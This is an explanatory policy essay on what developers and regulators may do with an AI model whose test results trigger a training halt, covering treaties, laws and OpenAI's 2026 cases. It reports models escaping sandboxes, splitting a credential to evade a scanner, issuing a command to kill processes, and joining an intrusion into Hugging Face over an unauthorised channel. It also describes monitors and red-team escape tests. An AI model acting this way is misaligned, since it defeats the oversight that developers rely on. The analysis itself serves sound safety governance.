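# What happens to an AI model that has triggered a training halt

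## What is left to decide once a model has triggered a halt?

A training halt is a stop to AI training runs of a defined kind, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Some proposals tie the halt to a trigger, which is a measured capability or behaviour that requires training to stop under an agreement, a law or a company's own policy. The model whose test result set off the halt, called the triggering model, still exists and can still run. Somebody has to decide its disposition, meaning whether to keep using it, study it, sell limited access to it, lock it away, hand it to a custodian or delete it.

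A hypothetical developer has agreed with its competitors that none of them will train a model past a certain score on a shared set of tests. Four months into a training run, with perhaps three weeks to go, its testers find that the latest version of the model scores over the limit. They repeat the test and get the same result, so the company stops the run that evening. The company has kept its promise, but it now has a nearly finished model on its servers that is more capable than anything it sells, and the agreement has no clause on what its staff may do with that model.

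On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed something close to this. He called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would undertake not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (bdnews24, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a long halt, drafts a treaty under which an international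 body could order a pause if monitoring of a training run revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

A capability limit can trigger a halt only once there is a model to test. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a limit on the amount of computation in a training run, which can stop the run before anything dangerous exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they fall back on computation for their main thresholds because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Choosing a capability trigger therefore means accepting that any halt it causes will leave a model to deal with.

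### What the developer is holding

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer builds the weights from scratch using a very large body of data. Post-training changes the weights of an existing model further, for example through fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and does not change the weights.

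During training, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a model that somebody can run. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studies whether post-training makes models invent more references. Its design relies on publicly available checkpoints of the same base model at four stages: straight after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning. The developer in the invented case has saved checkpoints too. If its decision about "the model" covers only the last one, it still has the one from the week before, which may be almost as capable and may have no failed tests only because nobody tested it.

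Training and inference use the same kind of hardware, but stopping one does not stop the other. The halt has even freed a large number of chips for inference. Scher and colleagues' draft concentrates on preventing training. They write that if a system exists that could cause catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. That is one reason they want to halt before anybody trains such a system, which the invented developer has already done.

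If the developer promises to treat the triggering model as a frozen model, it keeps the weights but may not train them further. The model's abilities can still grow if it is given more computation when it is used. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how developers now use this computation to let a model reason step by step before it answers, so that a smaller model with a lot of computation can beat a larger one on reasoning tasks. A test run with little computation is therefore a poor guide to what the same weights will do with much more. The paper also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5 and made it the better model through post-training, which is a reason to include post-training in the halt.

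"Further training" is also a vague term. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a common method of fine-tuning in which engineers leave the original checkpoint unchanged and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, to load alongside it. The combination behaves differently from the original model even though the original weights are the same. Engineers can also merge several checkpoints by averaging their weights, without any training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods. That definition probably covers training an adapter, but it is much less clear whether it covers averaging.

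### Copying, running and teaching

Three properties of weights make the disposition hard to settle, and hard to enforce afterwards.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly. In *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, the blogger madplay summarises the argument of Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that models are software, so people can duplicate them almost instantly and run many copies at once. A thief who takes weights, unlike one who takes plutonium, leaves the original in place. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Once a copy is public, there is little left to decide about what happens to the model. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent people from using openly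 released weights, and aim only to stop large modifications to them.

The weights can also be used without further work. A model whose training stopped three weeks early can still answer questions, probably well. The missing weeks might have made it more polite or more reliable, but they probably weren't needed for the ability that set off the trigger, since the testers have already measured that ability.

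Finally, developers can use a model's outputs to train other models. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model acquires some of the abilities of a stronger "teacher", sometimes very cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reported fine-tuning cost of about $10,000 for one model that kept much of its teacher's skill in mathematics, coding and document analysis, excluding the unreported cost of pre-training. The same report notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot by itself advance the frontier. Distillation from the triggering model would not produce a more capable model, but it could produce several that are almost as capable, and deleting the teacher would not affect them. A strict halt would forbid distillation because it is a form of training, but developers could save the outputs and train on them after the halt.

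Outsiders can distil a model only if they can get its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months and would trail by thirteen to fourteen if they could not follow closely behind. That difference reflects not only distillation but also published research, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already proved. Still, a model that nobody outside the company can query gives rivals much less to learn from. The developer loses nothing, since it can still collect as many outputs as it likes.

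### The possible dispositions

The main choices range from carrying on as before to deleting the model. In the table, "capabilities research" means work intended to make future AI models more capable or cheaper to train.

| Disposition | What people can still do with the model | Can the choice be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted internal use | The developer's staff can run it for any purpose, including capabilities research | Staff can stop at any time, but the code, results and training data they obtained with it remain |
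| Internal use for listed purposes | Staff can run it for named tasks, such as repairing security flaws | Yes, and the developer can lengthen the list as easily as shorten it |
| Safety research only | Approved researchers can test it, examine its workings and try out safeguards | Yes, though nobody can unlearn findings that also help to build stronger models |
| Restricted deployment | Selected users can run it, or a wider group can run it with some abilities blocked | The developer can withdraw access, but cannot recall outputs that users have saved or any weights it handed over |
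| Sealed storage by the developer | Nothing, as long as the developer respects its own seal | Yes, at any moment and by the developer alone |
| Escrow (custody by a third party) | Nothing, unless the agreed conditions allow the custodian to run or release it | Yes, on those conditions; if the developer kept a copy, it can ignore them |
| Destruction | Nothing, if no copy survives | No, although the developer could train a similar model after the halt at the cost of a new run |

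A decision about the model can be reversible in two senses: the company can change the decision, or it can undo the effects. A company can nearly always allow more use later. It can also restrict use again, but it cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime. Keeping the model in sealed storage for a month delays its use by a month, while a month of unrestricted internal use may produce a better training method that people will still know after access ends. This is an argument for starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them later, but not for destroying the model, because destruction cannot be reversed.

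In practice, companies combine these options even without a halt. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also announced a 14-day waiting period after training, during which nobody may use a new model for capabilities research. Because release and internal use are separate decisions, outsiders cannot tell from a cancelled release alone whether staff still use the model. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model in September after poor safety results.

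### Which use is the risky one

Whether a given way of handling the model is prudent or pointless depends on why training stopped. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory tests for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development. A developer whose model triggers a halt by failing the cyber test should worry about different people than one whose model fails the automated-research test.

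Suppose the test in the invented case measured skill at breaking into computers, or knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. The harm would then come mainly from people who want to do these things and can get access to the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats this as misuse, which depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. Wide release is the risky use, and theft of the weights is risky for the same reason, since it also gives outsiders access. Letting a few vetted engineers use the model to find security flaws in the company's own software adds little danger and may remove some. Internal use for listed purposes therefore makes sense, as does restricted deployment if the blocks work.

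If the test instead measured how much of AI research the model can do unaided, internal use is the use to restrict, even though it looked like the cautious option for a model with hacking skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme of this ability as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The developer's own training team could undermine the halt in the course of its normal work, by using the model to raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training computation produces. METR, an independent evaluator, had already found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Keeping the model away from customers does almost nothing about this, since a law firm that drafts contracts with it doesn't threaten the halt.

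If testers caught the model deceiving them or acting outside its instructions, the risk arises wherever it runs with the means to act, including in tests, regardless of who uses it or why. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame reported that METR counted about 1,200 agents communicating over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joining the intrusion. A decision to keep a model for "safety research only" would have permitted that kind of test. The important limits for a model with this sort of record are on its tools, network connections and access to other systems. Studying its internal workings without giving it any of these carries far less risk.

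One model can set off several triggers. The Hugging Face intrusion required both the skill to break in and the disposition to go outside the test, and rules written for only one of these problems would not have covered the other.

A limit on general ability, such as Pachocki's, gives the least guidance on what to do with the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) to about 0.91 (GPT-4), and that below 0.8 the company saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer that stopped at such a limit would know that its model was unusually capable but not at what, so it could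 not yet say which uses to forbid. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly object that tests for specific dangers cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. Until testers know more, it is hard to justify anything beyond sealed storage and closely contained testing for such a model.

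## What do proposed agreements and existing laws say about the weights?

The agreement in the invented case had no clause on what to do with the model, and most real drafts and statutes have none either. Some limit training and others limit release, so a model that its developer has trained but not released mostly falls outside both.

### What the draft treaty forbids

Scher and colleagues have written one of the most detailed draft agreements for a halt, with fifteen articles and commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The upper limit is slightly below what developers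 were using for near-leading models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft treaty sets a separate limit for models that already exist when it enters into force. It counts any further training of them as post-training and caps each run at 10²³ FLOP. By the draft's conversion figures, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would reach that cap in about 17 minutes. Neither Article IV nor the definitions provide for adding up several runs on the same model.

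The proposed treaty addresses capabilities through the monitoring of approved training runs. The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer it, can demand checkpoints of the model, including the final one. If the body finds something worrying, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. A government that discovers a run over the limit must report and stop it, and only the technical body can let it resume.

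These orders all concern the training run. If the technical body pauses a run on day 40 because the day-39 checkpoint is too helpful to someone designing a pathogen, the operator may not train any further, but it still has that checkpoint, and Article IV does not prohibit using it. The technical body may have a copy too. Article XIII lets its officials test models at their own facilities or in monitored data centres, and denies other governments access unless the owner agrees. It has no rule for what the officials should do with their copy afterwards.

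The technical body can also grant exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. These exceptions can allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A safety researcher who only wants to run the paused model doesn't need an exception.

### Permission to run existing models

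The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues deliberately allows inference, so companies could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT on monitored chips. This gives countries a reason to join. Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a halt is politically easier if people can keep the AI they already use. Barnett bases this permission on the judgement that existing systems "are not catastrophically dangerous".

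He defines that phrase broadly, to cover models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to develop such models, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A model that sets off a trigger for automated AI research may well meet this definition, and so may one that fails a test for biological weapons. The permission therefore depends on a judgement that the triggering model's test results cast doubt on.

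This problem is worse if governments sign the treaty because one model alarmed them, since that model will already exist when the treaty enters into force. Its developer could not train it much further, but would have the same permission to run it as owners of older models have to run theirs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the controls on inference they consider necessary for a catastrophic model would also apply to one that could substantially automate AI development, because it might find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. But they have not drafted those controls. In their commentary on Article VII, they explain that inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether someone is using an old one for dangerous work. They describe the task as manageable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously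 seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. That judgement now looks out of date, because by June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described AI systems as already automating AI research and development.

Under the controls on inference that Barnett outlines, inspectors could look for forbidden work on the chips, such as weapons design or AI research, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to monitor much smaller clusters, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1,000 gigabytes, so a model of that size would just about fit on an exempt cluster.

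Barnett also comes closer than the treaty does to a rule on what should happen to the weights. He argues that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance in case copies of the weights leave the company. He does not rely on deletion, which he thinks nobody could verify.

### Whether other articles fill the gap

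Article VIII bans research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it. On a natural reading, the ban applies whether a person or a model does the research, so the developer could not lawfully use the model that triggered the halt for such research. This would be hard to enforce. The checks in Article IX include interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors placed in high-risk organisations, and Barnett concedes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can automate the work. The ban also doesn't address the risk from a model whose dangerous skill is hacking or biology.

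Officials might stretch some of the treaty's general powers to cover an existing model. Article VII lets the technical body have chips switched off if it cannot rule out their use for prohibited activities, but running an existing model isn't one of those activities. Article XI lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, restrict a country's AI activities after finding a violation. An approved run that produced an unexpectedly capable model would not be a violation. The director-general can make emergency changes to the computation thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of banned research, but cannot use this power to restrict a particular model. The changes last for thirty days without the council's approval.

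The best way to cover the running of a named model is probably through the definitions, which allow the technical body to elaborate what counts as a "dangerous AI activity". The body could try to add running that model to the definition. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty by consensus. Either way, officials would write the rule after the model existed, and the country whose company owned the model might well be one of the two countries with a veto.

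The draft's rules on destruction are far more exact for chips than for weights. Even a broken AI chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction by an approved method. A country that leaves the treaty must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision, so that it cannot deploy dangerous systems. The draft has no equivalent certificate for destroying a model and no list of models that developers must give up.

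The draft AI treaty would let people keep running all existing models, even though between 50 and 100 were already above its limit in mid-2025. This is a little surprising, because one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set a limit below the existing maximum but listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap. Many of the AI models above the limit have openly released weights, which is a good reason not to try to scrap them. That reason doesn't apply to a model that triggered a halt and has never left its developer's servers. A list of such models to scrap would be easy enough to write, though harder to enforce than the naval one because weights, unlike warships, can be copied quickly.

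### What the laws in Europe, California and New York reach

The European Union's AI Act probably gives regulators the strongest relevant power of any of these laws. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

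These powers cover products on a market, and the triggering model may never be placed on one. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Recital 97, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. The recital limits this to processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

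The European Commission would have grounds to argue that the EU AI Act covers an unreleased model, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk (presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP) to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. A company that used the unreleased model for customer service would have difficulty claiming that this use was purely internal. But if its researchers used the model only to design a successor, that use would probably fall outside the Act. Even if the Act applied, a recall would not necessarily help. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Returning the triggering model would change nothing, because the provider already has it.

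California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months.

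No official can use SB 53 to order a company to stop using a model. But the law does require developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is not much to a business of this size. If a company's framework promised to seal any model that triggered a halt, California could enforce that promise. The company could also change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

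New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to the Californian law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this prohibition and replaced much of the text with California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Officials would learn about a dangerous model sooner under the shorter deadline, but they would gain no new power over its weights.

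In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to disable access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals after discovering that users could bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, a model released only days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Such an order restricts who may use a model but leaves the weights with the developer. The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to share unreleased models with the government. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes this process as voluntary.

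### Anthropic's proposal for blocking releases

In its June policy statement, Anthropic also called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, beyond what current law or the bills then before Congress provided. The accompanying Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

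A government agency could intervene if a developer skipped these steps, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic lists options for lawmakers, including fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already deployed. It also lists possible checks on the agency, such as making it go to court first.

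Whether the agency could restrict internal use depends on what "deployed" means. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development, storage and use, which is broad enough to cover weights on a disk. Its proposed six-monthly risk reports would include any internally deployed model that is substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers. But the list of remedies does not mention internal use, and a developer would no doubt argue that "deployed" there means released. Staff might also have been using a triggering model for months before the next report was due. Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period addresses internal use more directly.

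There is a similar gap for a model that deceives its developer. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to report to the government within 15 days if a model used deception to subvert their controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if it did so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This exemption makes sense for routine testing, but it also means that a model could cause a halt by failing such a test without the developer having to report it. None of the listed remedies would let the agency stop a training run or order a developer to seal or delete weights.

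### The one bill that provides for destruction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes two tasks that bear on existing weights. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

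Which of these a triggering model would face depends on the definition of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives a wider definition, taken from a summary of the bill, covering AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The wider definition could include a model whose developer stopped training three weeks before the end. Under the narrower one, most triggering models would probably escape destruction, and the department would remove capabilities from them instead.

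Removing a skill from a model usually means changing its weights through more training, so the halt would need an exception for it. Officials would have to distinguish a training run that removes hacking skill from one that also improves something else. The removal would also achieve very little if a little fine-tuning could restore the skill.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams, so its sponsors evidently have internal use in mind. If a developer used the model that triggered the pause to build a more advanced one during the pause, that would be development in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the pause would stop staff from using the model to work out better training methods for later. The question may remain theoretical, because the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles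 Times.

The table sets out how each instrument would apply to a triggering model.

| Instrument | Training | Internal use | Release | Destruction of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training of older models; officials can pause approved runs | Allowed, except for banned research | Banned for superintelligence; no specific rule for other models | No rule, though there are detailed rules for chips |
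| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from development | Probably outside the Act if purely internal | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No rule |
| California's SB 53 (law) | No limit | Large developers must manage the risks and report on them | Developers must publish safety information; officials cannot block release | No rule |
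| New York's RAISE Act (law, effective January 2027) | No limit | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | No rule |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | No limit | Developers must report on riskier internal models; the agency's power to restrict them is unclear | An agency could seek to block new models or restrict released ones | No rule |
| Sanders and Casar bill (proposal) | Advanced development paused; superintelligence banned permanently | Aimed at AI that builds AI; other uses unclear | Needs federal approval; banned for superintelligence | Required for superintelligence, under federal supervision |

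## What did OpenAI do with models that crossed its thresholds or failed its tests?

OpenAI had to decide what to do with such models several times in 2026, and no law or treaty settled the question. It withdrew one model and later gave it back to staff, sealed another, kept developing a third until it could release it, and cancelled the release of a fourth. In its posts on these cases, OpenAI never reported deleting a model.

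### A model withdrawn and then restored

The first case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. The model started to get around its restrictions while a limited group of staff were using it. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

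OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When engineers replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous, because in one missed case the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Staff regained their limited access some weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July.

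The developer fixed the problem partly by training the model further, which a rule freezing the model would have forbidden. Under such a rule, the developer would have had to rely on the monitor alone or leave the model switched off.

Withdrawing the experiment that ended up on GitHub did little to stop its method from spreading. The experiment was an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI's model had found a better method. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-breaking entries that cite the method.

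### The prototype that OpenAI sealed

OpenAI was stricter with the model that drove the intrusion into Hugging Face in July. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype that was never meant for release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and removed researchers' access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, calls this quarantining the weights. OpenAI still stores the weights and can presumably decrypt them.

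With the weights sealed, OpenAI's staff investigated the model using saved records of its actions and reasoning during training and testing. Such records can explain a lot about a model's behaviour, but nobody can use them to run new experiments on it. METR and the safety group Redwood Research published a separate investigation.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no quarantine for Sol, which it had already launched. There are fair reasons for treating the two models differently, since the prototype led the attack and the customer version of Sol runs with safeguards that were absent from the tests. But quarantining the prototype was also much less disruptive, because it had no customers.

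### What the Preparedness Framework required

Neither of these decisions depended on a capability threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles models with dangerous abilities. The version in force in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

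- With the help of tools but no human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at this level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

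The 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. That score already took safeguards into account, so the older rule is closer to the newer one than it looks. Still, the newer rule ends the halt once OpenAI has specified a suitable standard, which the company can do on paper.

Neither the instruction to halt nor the rest of the section on Critical models specifies what should happen to the weights. Staff may keep using such a model internally if the safeguards are good enough. This is odd for AI self-improvement, where the same instruction applies. A model can reach Critical there by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. By then staff would have been using it for AI research for months, and an order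 to stop developing the model would not prevent them from continuing that research with it.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had more or less conceded this in the framework itself, where it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another post on the forum, takes Critical to mean that the developer should stop training, ideally go back to an earlier checkpoint, and delete the model if necessary.

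### Astra from the first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Development and internal use could continue where they met these requirements, which OpenAI had set itself.

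By then the Hugging Face intrusion had already led to other pauses, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes. Immediately after the intrusion, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It lifted this inference pause one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

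Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. The announcement did not mention any pause in pre-training. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of other workloads waited for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI had also begun to monitor all of Astra's inference with tools.

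OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. It did not say why, but the rest of its post suggests it did so because it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it restarted the largest run. Researchers could gather that evidence only by running and testing models, and the pause had stopped some of this work because safety experiments in which a model runs code need the same isolation as any other experiment that does.

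OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the large run had restarted on 28 August under the new requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI now classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had chained several flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

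In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. The company also built a test with decoys, based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI had designed the test around a known failure and had trained Astra to respect restrictions of this kind.

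OpenAI restricted Astra's deployment. Ordinary users would get the model without its most advanced hacking abilities. Those would go first to a small group of testers, then to people doing defensive work through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. A monitor would watch for unauthorised actions by the model. If it paused a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user might have to review the action before the model could continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also noted. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

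### Whether this was the halt that the framework called for

OpenAI can argue that it complied. It tightened security as soon as it suspected that Astra might be Critical, held back the riskiest training and had safeguards in place before it confirmed the classification. These steps cost money and delayed its research.

But the rule about halting development had almost no effect, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and approved its safeguards in the same post. The company therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The large training run had resumed four days earlier. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

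OpenAI kept building on the model. The larger training runs it had held back were, in its own words, for "future versions of Astra". It did not go back to an earlier checkpoint or delete anything, though the stricter of the two LessWrong readings would have required it to.

OpenAI keeps and releases such models partly for defence. It wants people who protect computer systems to use Astra to find flaws before attackers do, and it expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. It also argues from its experience with the long-horizon model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every failure, so some problems will appear only in limited, monitored use.

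The first argument supports giving Astra to vetted defenders, but it does not explain why everyone else needed it within a month. The second supports careful internal use more than release. Acting on it also carries risk, since by OpenAI's account the long-horizon model's failures appeared on real systems and one reached the public internet.

### The September pause and how it ended

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was much broader than the earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

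OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, and used them to break out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

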